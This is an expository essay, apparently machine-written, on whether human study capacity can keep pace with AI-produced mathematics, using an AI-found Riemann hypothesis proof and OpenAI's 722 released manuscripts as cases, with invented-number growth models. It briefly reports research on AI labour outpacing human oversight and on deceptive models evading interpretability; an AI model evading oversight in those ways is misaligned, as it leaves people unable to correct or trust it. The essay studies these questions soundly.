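# Human learning speed and the pace of machine knowledge production

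## What it means to keep up with knowledge

How fast people learn limits how much new knowledge they can understand. For most of the history of science this mattered little to a field as a whole, because people also produced the knowledge, and whoever found a result usually understood it. AI systems have begun to separate producing knowledge from understanding it, above all in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of computer code, and a day later the organisation that maintains the checking software declared "full confidence" in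 it. McBurnett (2026) points out in *After the heroes* that no human has read the code through.

People disagree about whether they can keep up with output like this, that is, understand new findings about as fast as they appear. Some expect better teaching and summaries to let people keep up. Others think no explanation could be enough, because the output grows faster than the hours people have for study. There are also proposals to study only some of the results, to divide the study among specialists, or to use checked results without understanding them. All of these positions depend on a few concepts that people often don't distinguish in everyday speech.

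### From information to understanding

People have known since antiquity that there are infinitely many prime numbers (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). A sentence in a file stating this is information, even if nobody opens the file. A sentence stating that there are finitely many primes is also information, since information can be false. A result is a claim together with grounds for it, such as a proof or an experiment. Results are the sensible unit for counting what machines produce, because a longer write-up of the same theorem adds words but no new result. A pupil who hears the theorem from a competent teacher and believes it has knowledge, because her belief is true and she has good reason to hold it.

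Her classmate understands the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, because she can explain why it holds, extend the argument and see where it fails. To prove it, she takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so the list is missing at least one prime. She can adapt this argument to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. She multiplies any finite list of such primes together, multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1. The result leaves a remainder of 3, so at least one of its prime factors must too, and no prime on the list divides it. She can also see that the same method fails for primes that leave a remainder of 1. If she starts from 5, she gets 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is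 3 × 7, and both of those primes leave a remainder of 3.

Nearly everyone is in the first pupil's position with the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis bears on how closely one can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Datta writes that there are 78,498 primes below one million, and a calculation of Gauss's gives about 78,627. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that the hypothesis formally places every "non-trivial zero" of the zeta function at a real part of one-half. Anyone who followed the news in November 2026 can now know that this is true, but very few could say why, or would notice if someone misreported the key step.

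Philosophers draw roughly the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts knowledge, which can be easy to acquire and come in isolated pieces, with understanding, which takes more work and concerns how things connect. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm traces back to Aristotle the view that a person moves from knowing that something happened to understanding why by learning its cause. But learning the cause doesn't seem to be enough. As the philosopher Duncan Pritchard observes, someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides will still ask how. Several philosophers therefore tie understanding to abilities, such as a mechanic's ability to make sense of an engine she has never seen. Others, including Kareem Khalifa, reply that ordinary knowledge involves abilities too, and philosophers still disagree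 about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge.

For the speed of learning, it matters whether one person can pass understanding to another. Telling someone that the train leaves at 4:15 passes on the knowledge at once, but a teacher who explains diabetes can't be sure her students will understand it as she does. Linda Zagzebski thinks that each person has to grasp things first-hand, and Alison Hills thinks that understanding is a skill, which makes it as hard to transmit as other skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an example for the opposing view, in which a latecomer who says "traffic" seems to pass on his understanding of the delay in one word. One word is enough because the listener already has the concepts. For a theorem at the edge of number theory, acquiring the concepts is most of the work, so both camps should expect passing on an understanding of it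 to take many hours.

People also judge their own understanding poorly. They commonly believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but the psychologist Frank Keil finds that they are often badly wrong. Feeling clear about a topic after reading a good summary is therefore weak evidence of understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes looking instead for five abilities: to reason with the material, explain it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The tests it proposes have not yet been tried.

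### Comprehension, critical assessment and retained capability

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni extend the idea from single learners to scientific communities. Heidari works on machine learning and Mohseni on philosophy, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They divide understanding into three parts.

Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim and its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and reject it if necessary. In the primes example, this would mean catching the common mistake of thinking that multiplying the first few primes and adding 1 always yields a new prime. The number 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is not prime because it equals 59 × 509. Capability retention is the community's ability to keep doing such work without depending wholly on a particular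 AI system, and to train newcomers to do it.

Heidari and Mohseni think that people can often still comprehend what AI systems produce, and that heavy reliance weakens critical assessment and retained capability more readily than comprehension. They cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help later showed weaker conceptual understanding and debugging, and did not save significant time. The result is consistent with what Heidari and Mohseni fear, but it is far from showing that a whole science would lose its skills.

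How much a person needs to understand depends on their job. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a materials scientist and a community representative, who can each understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things.

### Verified findings and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni use this account to distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is a claim whose correctness someone has checked by methods the field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that some people can also explain, defend and contest. Medicine has long used findings that are verified but not fully understood. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni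 do not object to using such findings, but they want papers to label them and people to study first the ones whose failure would do the most harm.

Mathematicians now have an unusually strong way to verify a proof without understanding it. An ordinary proof is written in prose for experts and skips steps they can fill in. A formal proof spells out every step in code so that a program can check each one. Most of the proofs discussed here are written in a programming language called Lean. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if it derives the stated theorem from basic axioms without gaps. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. The kernel follows fixed rules and doesn't use the statistical guesswork of the AI model that may have written the proof.

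*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted eight days before the announcement. He wanted to know if the theorem as written in Lean means the same as the original conjecture, if the code compiles, if it really proves that theorem, and if the proof passes only because of a bug in the kernel. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* attributes the remaining risk entirely to bugs shared by all the checkers. This omits Buzzard's first question, since code without bugs can still prove something slightly different from what people think it proves. The Lean community investigated all four questions and certified the result, but none of the answers explains the proof. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't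 even know why the theorem is true."

That was on November 24, and the situation changed within days. According to *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, on the Czech site Root.cz, a group at Anthropic working with Claude had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 by November 25. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then published an account of the basic argument in 15 steps, and two expositions in ordinary mathematical language appeared, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the work on these two expositions, and no independent person has reviewed them in full. Rubinstein's 15 steps look like a better sign of progress than the shorter proof, since a proof can be shortened without being understood. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expected it to take years to distil the ideas. Terence Tao of UCLA calls this work "proof digestion"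 and wants mathematicians to give it more of the credit that now goes to whoever proves a theorem first.

Relying on a computer to check a proof does not by itself prevent people from understanding it. In the 1970s, Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their program went through more cases than any person could check, and mathematicians argued over whether this counted as a proof. Heidari and Mohseni say that mathematicians came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both it and the program. An AI system, however, may produce a proof with no strategy that any person understands.

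### Why understanding matters

The most practical reason to understand a finding, even one that is correct and useful, is that people who understand why something works can anticipate where it will fail and repair it when it does. This includes failures of the AI systems themselves. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares a science of accurate but incomprehensible models to the play of a chess engine, whose "reasoning" does not map onto the concepts of human players. Scientists could use such models, but could not argue about them, extend them or tell when they break down.

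Heidari and Mohseni also argue that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and that they cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. They hold that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. Some philosophers dispute this last claim, since understanding can be too easy to count as an achievement, as when someone sees that a tumble-dryer has stopped because it was unplugged.

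Progress in AI is more likely to weaken the argument from error than the other two. Heidari and Mohseni concede that it would carry less weight if people could confirm that AI systems reliably serve human ends, but they think the other arguments would keep their full weight.

### Three readings of "keeping abreast"

Keeping up with knowledge could mean that one person follows every field, but nobody was managing that even well before AI began to produce knowledge. *Beweisprüfer und KI*, an article in the German magazine Spektrum, remarks that a mathematician at home in both analysis and geometry already counts as something of a universal scholar, and that specialists in one area can often barely follow the abstracts of papers in another. The current dispute is about two weaker standards.

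By one definition, each field keeps up through its own experts. Number theorists understand the new number theory, for example, and everyone else relies on them. By the weakest definition, humanity keeps up as long as someone somewhere understands each finding. A finding can meet the weakest definition without meeting the first. Some areas of mathematics have fewer than a dozen people in them, according to Spektrum. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked people who write formal proofs to check an argument of his, because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. The check succeeded after half a year. Humanity had kept up with the theorem because Scholze understood it, but it is harder to say that his field had.

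Machine-made results can fail even the weakest standard. IBTimes UK reports that Alpöge himself admitted limited mastery of some of the mathematics in his proof, so probably no single person understood the whole proof on the day it was released.

No one person has to understand all the knowledge a group holds, since several people can each understand a part and question one another. But if no member understands any of it, the group has only an empty sort of understanding, a danger that Heidari and Mohseni take from the philosopher Kenneth Boyd. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, a repository is a resource that adds to collective understanding only through usable connections to what people can do, so storing an answer is not enough. Everyone already relies on experts, but people can question a human expert who understands a finding and hold her to account, which they cannot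 do when nobody understands it.

### Stock, flow and doubling time

A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the theorems in a library, and a flow is an amount that arrives over a period, such as the theorems added in a year. Whether people keep abreast depends on two flows: the number of new findings in a year and the number that people can come to understand in that year, called their study capacity. The backlog of findings that people have verified but not yet understood is a stock.

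Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. A flow that starts at F and doubles every D years reaches F × 2^(t/D) after t years. A quantity that grows 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and one that grows 41% a year doubles in about two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field begins with 1,000 verified findings and its experts understand them all. In the first year 100 new ones arrive, and the yearly number doubles every year after that. The experts can come to understand 100 more findings each year.

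| Year | New verified findings | Newly understood | Verified, total | Understood, total | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 92% |
| 3 | 400 | 100 | 1,700 | 1,300 | 76% |
| 4 | 800 | 100 | 2,500 | 1,400 | 56% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 100 | 4,100 | 1,500 | 37% |

After five years, the experts understand 50% more than when they started, but they have also fallen 2,600 findings behind. People can therefore understand more than ever while losing touch with their field.

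The share of findings understood depends heavily on whether the flow of new findings keeps growing. If the flow had been 200 a year from the start, the backlog would still have grown, by 100 findings a year, but the share understood would have levelled off towards one half. When the flow keeps doubling and study capacity stays fixed, the share falls towards zero.

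## The argument that no explanation can keep people abreast

In the invented field in the table above, the number of new findings doubles every year, so explaining them better would only delay the point at which the experts fall behind. Suppose AI systems taught so well that the experts could understand 1,000 new findings a year instead of 100. They would keep up in the second, third and fourth years, when 200, 400 and 800 findings arrive, but fall behind in the fifth, when 1,600 arrive. Teaching that is ten times better would give them a little over three more years.

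The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a limited number of hours for study, and the total across all people grows slowly.
2. Understanding a finding takes at least some minimum number of hours, even when the explanation is perfect.
3. Machine output, meaning the number of results that AI systems produce in a year, grows faster than the total hours people have for study, and goes on doing so.
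4. Therefore the share of new findings that people understand eventually falls, and keeps falling towards zero, however good the explanations are.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since a year has only 8,760 hours. The shorter of the two prose expositions of the Riemann hypothesis proof illustrates the second. It has 1,155 pages, so a mathematician who reads a page every ten minutes needs about 190 hours to read it. A better exposition would be shorter, but it is hard to believe that any exposition could reduce the reading time to zero.

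According to this argument, people fall behind because they don't have enough hours to learn everything AI systems produce. This would be true even if, as optimists about AI hope, all the results were correct, the systems were honest and patient, and every explanation were as clear as possible.

### Why a better explanation buys only a delay

Study capacity is the number of people times the study hours each has, divided by the hours needed per finding. The number of people grows at rate g_N and machine output at rate g_K. Both are continuous rates, calculated as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 4% a year is ln(1.04), or about 0.039. If hours per person and hours per finding stay the same, study capacity also grows at g_N.

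As long as capacity exceeds output, people can understand everything new. Once output overtakes capacity, the share of new findings that people can understand is capacity divided by output. If that share is s at some moment, then t years later it is

s × e^(−(g_K − g_N) × t)

so it shrinks at the rate g_K − g_N. Now let better teaching cut the hours needed per finding by a factor m, the explanation gain. The share jumps to m times what it was and then shrinks at the same rate as before. It is back where it started after d years, when m × e^(−(g_K − g_N) × d) = 1. Solving for d gives

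d = ln(m) ÷ (g_K − g_N)

The gain therefore delays any given shortfall, such as people understanding only half of what is new, by d years.

The following hypothetical figures show the delay for several explanation gains and rates of output growth, assuming that the number of people who study grows by 4% a year.

| Explanation gain | Output doubles every ten years | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every four months |
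|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 years | 1.1 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 | 77 years | 3.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 153 years | 7.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 | 230 years | 10.6 years | 3.4 years |

Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold gain adds only as much time as the first tenfold gain did, because the formula contains only the logarithm of m. The growth rates matter far more. Teaching that is ten times better lasts about 33 years if output doubles every ten years, but only about 13 months if output doubles every four months. In the slower case, the argument has little practical force. The argument therefore depends on how fast output grows compared with the number of experts.

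Other one-off improvements follow the same formula. Someone who studies ten hours a week could in principle study all 168. If everybody did so while output doubled yearly, the extra hours would delay falling behind by about 4.1 years. Dividing the work better doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes the most efficient division possible, in which no two people study the same finding. That division meets only the weakest standard of keeping abreast, which is that at least one person understands each finding. If a field wants ten people to understand each finding, so that they can question each other, its capacity drops to a tenth.

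Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, derives nearly the same formula for a related problem, the hours that patent examiners, courts and peer reviewers need to review AI-assisted submissions. If the review load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate, by contrast, roughly doubles the time that remains. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review, and treats extra reviewers and better tools as ways to delay overload.

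Naito describes the model as an uncalibrated hypothesis about reviewing, not learning. It leaves out fields where a program can check correctness, which would exclude proofs written in Lean. That exclusion makes sense for review but not for understanding, because a proof still takes hours to study after Lean has checked it.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Writers have worried for decades that science is advancing faster than its readers can follow. They have mostly defended something like the third premise. The second premise, that even a perfect explanation takes some minimum effort to understand, gets much less attention, and some of these writers hope that explanation will solve the problem.

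In June 2000, *Nature* published *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. The narrator edits a scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years earlier. Research is now dominated by "metahumans", people who had gene therapy as embryos. They share their findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive, and the journals for ordinary people print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers. Human scientists now interpret metahuman work. Some decipher the texts, some take metahuman devices apart to find the principles behind them, and some try to work out from a distance what the metahuman laboratories are doing.

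The humans in Chiang's story lack the ability to follow the new science, and more study hours would not obviously help them. So the story supports a different, stronger claim than the numbered argument does, since that argument would hold even if people could understand every finding they studied. The humans can still understand some of the science. In the story, experiments have recently confirmed their reading of some metahuman papers on genetics, although the papers were ten years old by then.

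Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) warn in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that human understanding "risks being outpaced" by progress in large language models, the kind of AI system behind Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work, usually inspect a model from the outside or examine its internals. Under "agentic interpretability", the model would instead act as a teacher. Over a long conversation, it would keep track of what a person knows and where she is confused, and offer explanations she hasn't asked for. This would give her a better picture of how the model thinks.

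One imagined example is a chess model that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It picks a concept slightly above her level, sets puzzles that build up to it and answers her questions. One could test whether she has learned the concept by showing her new positions and asking her to predict where the model would apply it.

Kim and colleagues want people to keep up with what models know and how they behave. They don't discuss a growing pile of results, and they are hopeful about explanation, so at most they support the third premise. They propose a way to raise m in the formula but don't estimate by how much. They admit that the method depends on cooperative models and may miss important behaviour in deceptive ones. Models also often don't know why they behave as they do, which limits what they can teach about themselves.

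Heidari and Mohseni come closest to the conclusion. They write that if AI output grows faster than people's capacity to absorb it, the share of verified findings that people understand will fall. But they don't estimate either growth rate, and they don't claim that perfect explanation would fail, since they leave AI tutoring largely aside. They also don't treat the gap as a disaster in itself. They think each field can decide how large a gap it will accept, provided that researchers disclose when a paper relies on a finding nobody understands. Without that rule, such findings would spread through the literature as if someone understood them.

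Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. They argue this partly because they expect AI labour to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". In their more extreme scenarios, financial markets move too quickly for people to take part, and AI systems write laws that citizens cannot follow.

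Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that the pressure to serve them weakens as AI replaces them. This argument doesn't depend on slow learning, since even a population that understood everything could lose its influence this way. They mention research only as an area where one could make a similar argument. One remedy they suggest is to require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law and science themselves. Someone who accepted the numbered argument would expect that remedy to fail for science as a whole, although it might work for a body of law that people deliberately kept short.

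*The Industrialization of Research* makes a similar claim about evaluation, that no community of human reviewers could assess ten times as many publications as appear today. Because the claim is about a fixed amount, one could reply that reviewers might become ten times more efficient, which would be enough unless the number of publications kept growing.

### How a single explanation can fail

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that explanation can fail even when the explainer and listener are rational, honest and motivated, communicate perfectly, and already have some concepts in common. It can fail because the explainer first has to discover which concepts they share.

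The argument treats each party's knowledge as a network of concepts. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a concept that both parties know and build a chain from it to the new one. A biologist who wants to explain protein folding to a computer scientist could start from optimisation, which both of them know. But she can't directly observe what he knows, so she may start from amino acid sequences, which are unfamiliar to him, and fail to explain it.

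In the model, the explainer tries one concept after another until she finds one the listener shares. If she has N_R concepts and shares N_K of them with the listener, she needs N_R ÷ (N_K + 1) attempts on average. With 300 concepts, 10 of them shared, she needs about 27. If she learns 300 more that the listener doesn't have, she needs about 55. Greater expertise therefore makes explaining harder, unless the listener's knowledge grows too. If they share 30 concepts out of 300, she needs about 10 attempts.

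Each attempt takes both of them time, and neither knows how much they have in common. If they start out thinking that every possible amount of overlap is equally likely, they give the first attempt a one in two chance of success. A failure suggests that they share less than they had hoped, so they lower the chance to about one in three for the second attempt, and to about one in seven after five failures. If the time an attempt takes is worth 15% as much to them as success (an invented figure), it is sensible to give up at that point. With 10 shared concepts out of 300, the first five attempts all miss about 84% of the time, so two reasonable people usually stop trying even though a good explanation exists. They keep trying longer if they are confident from the start that they have common ground.

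The limit Truong and colleagues describe is different from the one in the numbered argument, though they also present it as set by time. It would apply even if there were only one finding to explain. The two parties stop because further search no longer seems worth the effort, even if they have plenty of time left. The model also leaves out the time learning takes, since the listener accepts a chain of any length once the explainer has found a shared concept to start from. In the numbered argument, learning time is what matters, and finding the right starting point takes none.

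The remedies differ as well. A teacher who knows her pupil doesn't have to search blindly, and Kim and colleagues want to give AI models this kind of knowledge of their users. It would shorten the search but not remove the hours of study that follow. It also exposes a weakness in Truong and colleagues' model, whose explainer learns about the listener only from her own failures. A real explainer can ask "Do you know any statistics?" before she begins. Truong and colleagues say that their results understate the difficulty, because they let the explainer move freely from any concept to any other and real knowledge is patchier. That is a fair point, but the blind search overstates the difficulty. Their model shows that explanation can fail under good conditions, but it gives much less reason to think that it usually will.

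If explaining gets harder as the explainer knows more, the hours needed per finding will rise as AI systems learn more, and the understood share will shrink faster than the formula's rate of g_K − g_N.

### Which premises people can deny

The derivation is simple, so any disagreement has to be about its premises. Two of the disputed premises are in the numbered list. The argument also rests on the unstated assumptions that each new result is something separate to learn and that people need to understand all of them.

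Results often overlap. The pupil who understood the theorem about primes learned a second theorem with little extra effort. If thousands of machine-made theorems follow from a few ideas, people only have to learn the ideas, and the growth rate that matters is that of new ideas. But a fixed ratio of results to ideas isn't enough to refute the argument. If every 1,000 results came down to one idea, the effect would be like an explanation gain of 1,000, which gives people 10.6 years when output doubles yearly. To keep up indefinitely, people would need each idea to cover more and more results over time.

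Others accept that the share falls but deny that it matters. Nobody has ever understood all of science, and Heidari and Mohseni say that the scientific community can't either. People could study only what bears on a decision, or only the most important findings, or use checked results without understanding them. Whether being selective is enough depends on how fast the part they need to study grows. If one finding in a hundred always deserves study, ignoring the rest cuts the work a hundredfold, but if findings double every year, the work returns to its original level in about seven years. The number of decisions people have to make may well grow more slowly, roughly in line with population, and people could then keep up with what they need to understand.

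The minimum number of hours needed to understand a finding is also open to dispute, but it is hard to deny that there is one. If output doubles every year and the number of people grows by 4%, the hours per finding would have to halve about every 13 months to keep the share of findings that people understand constant. A finding that takes 100 hours to understand today would have to take under nine minutes in ten years and less than a second in twenty. No teacher could make people learn that fast with the brains they have now. It might take a treatment like the one Chiang's narrator hopes for, which would gradually raise adult minds to the metahuman level.

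A more modest objection is that people may not be anywhere near the minimum yet. In the model of Truong and colleagues, explaining something to listeners who already know a lot takes much less time, so each thing people learn could make the next one quicker to learn. The further people are above the minimum today, the longer better teaching can delay their falling behind in total, and only measurements of how fast people learn can show how much room there is for improvement.

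Finally, growth in machine output may slow because computing power or interesting questions run short, or because people decide to slow it. Heidari and Mohseni already count releasing results faster than a community can examine them among the practices that impede understanding. If output levelled off at ten times people's study capacity, a tenfold gain from explanation would let people keep up with new findings indefinitely, rather than for only three years. A larger gain would also let them start on the backlog from the years of growth.

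## A test case: 722 machine-written mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model it had not released. The argument that no explanation can let people keep up with machine-produced knowledge has so far relied on invented figures. The manuscripts provide some real ones, and mathematicians' reactions to them show that people can fall behind for several reasons.

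### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on September 21, said that the company had begun training the model on August 28 and that the model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI released the full set of manuscripts two weeks later. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro.

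The 372 problems are a better measure of machine output than the 722 manuscripts, because a second proof of the same theorem adds no new theorem. Even 372 may be too high. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the problems, or about 234, and special cases for another 27%. They put the model's success rate at 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%, which falls to about 6% if only full solutions count. But the model may have solved problems that OpenAI left out, because the company published only what it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

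Most of the results had not yet been verified. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts formal proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The two figures are compatible, since 42% of the 372 main results is about 156. As of October 10, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The same issue was the first of Buzzard's four questions about the Riemann proof.

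On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics. The newsletter thezvi adds that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, and infers that the rest must be fairly reliable, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake. That inference will get stronger with time, because few people can have read more than a handful of the manuscripts closely in the first days.

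Two of the results show what a reader faces. One manuscript, 199 pages long, claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Another manuscript addresses whether any algorithm could decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. It is only 62 pages long, but its proof relies on two other new and unconfirmed results from the same release, so a reader has to study three manuscripts to understand it fully.

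### The dispute among mathematicians

Mathematicians had objected to this way of producing results before the October release. On September 11, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Origo's *Pusztító következményektől tartanak a tudósok* (2026) names Terence Tao, Maryna Viazovska and Pierre Deligne among them and reports that more than 5,400 people had signed the letter by September 13.

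The medallists argue that a solution to a hard problem is valuable largely because of the new ideas in it. Other mathematicians examine, discuss and simplify these ideas until some reach the textbooks, where the next generation can learn them. In the letter, which Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes at length, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that mass-producing true-or-false statements "could destroy fertile ground". They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly or citing earlier work. But they think AI could deepen and speed up the study of mathematics, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology. They therefore describe a problem that better decisions could solve, whereas the argument about study time implies that no decision about explanation could.

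OpenAI responded by asking some mathematicians to set up an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. They are unpaid and, according to AGMAI's website, have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

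AGMAI published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29, after more than 600 mathematicians and others had answered its survey. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, and asks those that run such tests anyway to release significant results as soon as possible. It says a mathematician who fully understands a result should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. When nobody understands the result, the company has extra duties, some of which OpenAI met.

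| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives that the community would host |
| Name the model and publish the prompts and a summary of its reasoning for each result | Left the model unnamed, and gave prompts and summaries for ten results |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average |
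| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied formal proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems posed, roughly 4,000 |
| Fund work on understanding the results, and let existing nonprofit bodies choose the recipients | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The entry on prompts is disputed. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not release the prompts, but Leech and colleagues found them for ten of the proofs. Engadget also writes that the advisory group confirmed the breakthroughs, but IBTimes Australia reports that the group spoke of solutions to "hundreds" of open questions without endorsing the findings. The second account better fits the group's role as an adviser.

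OpenAI gives several reasons for what it did. It wants the results to enable further progress, and it says it has to keep testing its internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. The model's pace had also surprised its own mathematicians, and the company wanted to give the field time to prepare. The group's advice partly supports OpenAI, because holding the results back until somebody understood them would have gone against the recommendation to publish promptly.

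Many mathematicians welcomed the results, and thezvi collects their reactions. Scott Aaronson called the day "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits on how well computers can solve certain hard problems. The release contained a claimed proof of it. Alex Kontorovich thought a person who proved the 7/8 result would have won a Fields Medal at once. Steven Strogatz picked out a new bound on the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns. That number grows roughly as n raised to some power, and the model lowered the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25.

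These reactions came within days and mostly concern the statements of the theorems. An expert who knows the history of the problem can see at a glance that 2.25 is a remarkable number, but learning why the result holds takes much longer. IBTimes Australia notes that experts usually need months or years to review a major result. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the advisory group called the release the start of a process and said people still needed time to understand the work.

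### How long it would take to study the manuscripts

A rough estimate of the time needed depends on four assumptions:

1. The average manuscript has 25 pages. This figure comes from an earlier OpenAI release in August, which presented ten results in what Scientific American describes as a nearly 250-page paper. The two October manuscripts described above are much longer, but they contain headline results and are probably not typical.
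2. An expert needs between one and eight hours per page, and so between 25 and 200 hours per manuscript. This range is a guess. Its lower end is six times slower than the ten minutes a page assumed earlier for reading an exposition of the Riemann proof, because the reader now has to work through the steps and test them.
3. The reader already knows the field. Anyone who has to learn the background first needs far longer.
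4. Someone who studies full time does so for 1,500 hours a year.

| Hours per manuscript | One reader for each of the 722 | In years of full-time study | Ten readers for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18,050 hours | 12 | 180,500 hours |
| 75 | 54,150 hours | 36 | 541,500 hours |
| 200 | 144,400 hours | 96 | 1,444,000 hours |

If the average manuscript had 50 pages, every figure in the table would double. If readers studied only one manuscript from each family, the totals would fall by almost half.

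The computing took much less time than study would. At three hours per result, the model needed about 1,100 hours if a "result" means a family, and about 2,200 if it means a manuscript. Having one person study each manuscript would therefore take between 8 and 130 times as many hours as producing it. This comparison leaves out the failed attempts. If we also assume that all 4,000 problems took three hours each, the model used 12,000 hours, and study would take only 1.5 to 12 times as long. Hours of computing also differ from hours of study, because a company can spread "three hours of ChatGPT Pro" over many machines and finish in minutes.

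People can also divide the work. If the 722 manuscripts were split among as many experts as had signed the letter by September 13, each expert would need 3 to 27 hours of study. With ten readers per manuscript, each would need 33 to 267 hours, or at most about nine weeks of full-time study. Mathematicians could therefore absorb one release of this size if they were willing to put other work aside.

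In practice, mathematicians couldn't divide the work so evenly, because few people know enough about any one area. Suppose ten of the manuscripts fall in an area with a dozen specialists, each of whom wants to understand everything new in it. Each specialist would need 250 to 2,000 hours, or two to sixteen months of full-time study. They could fall behind even if mathematicians as a whole had more than enough time.

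### Three causes of the backlog

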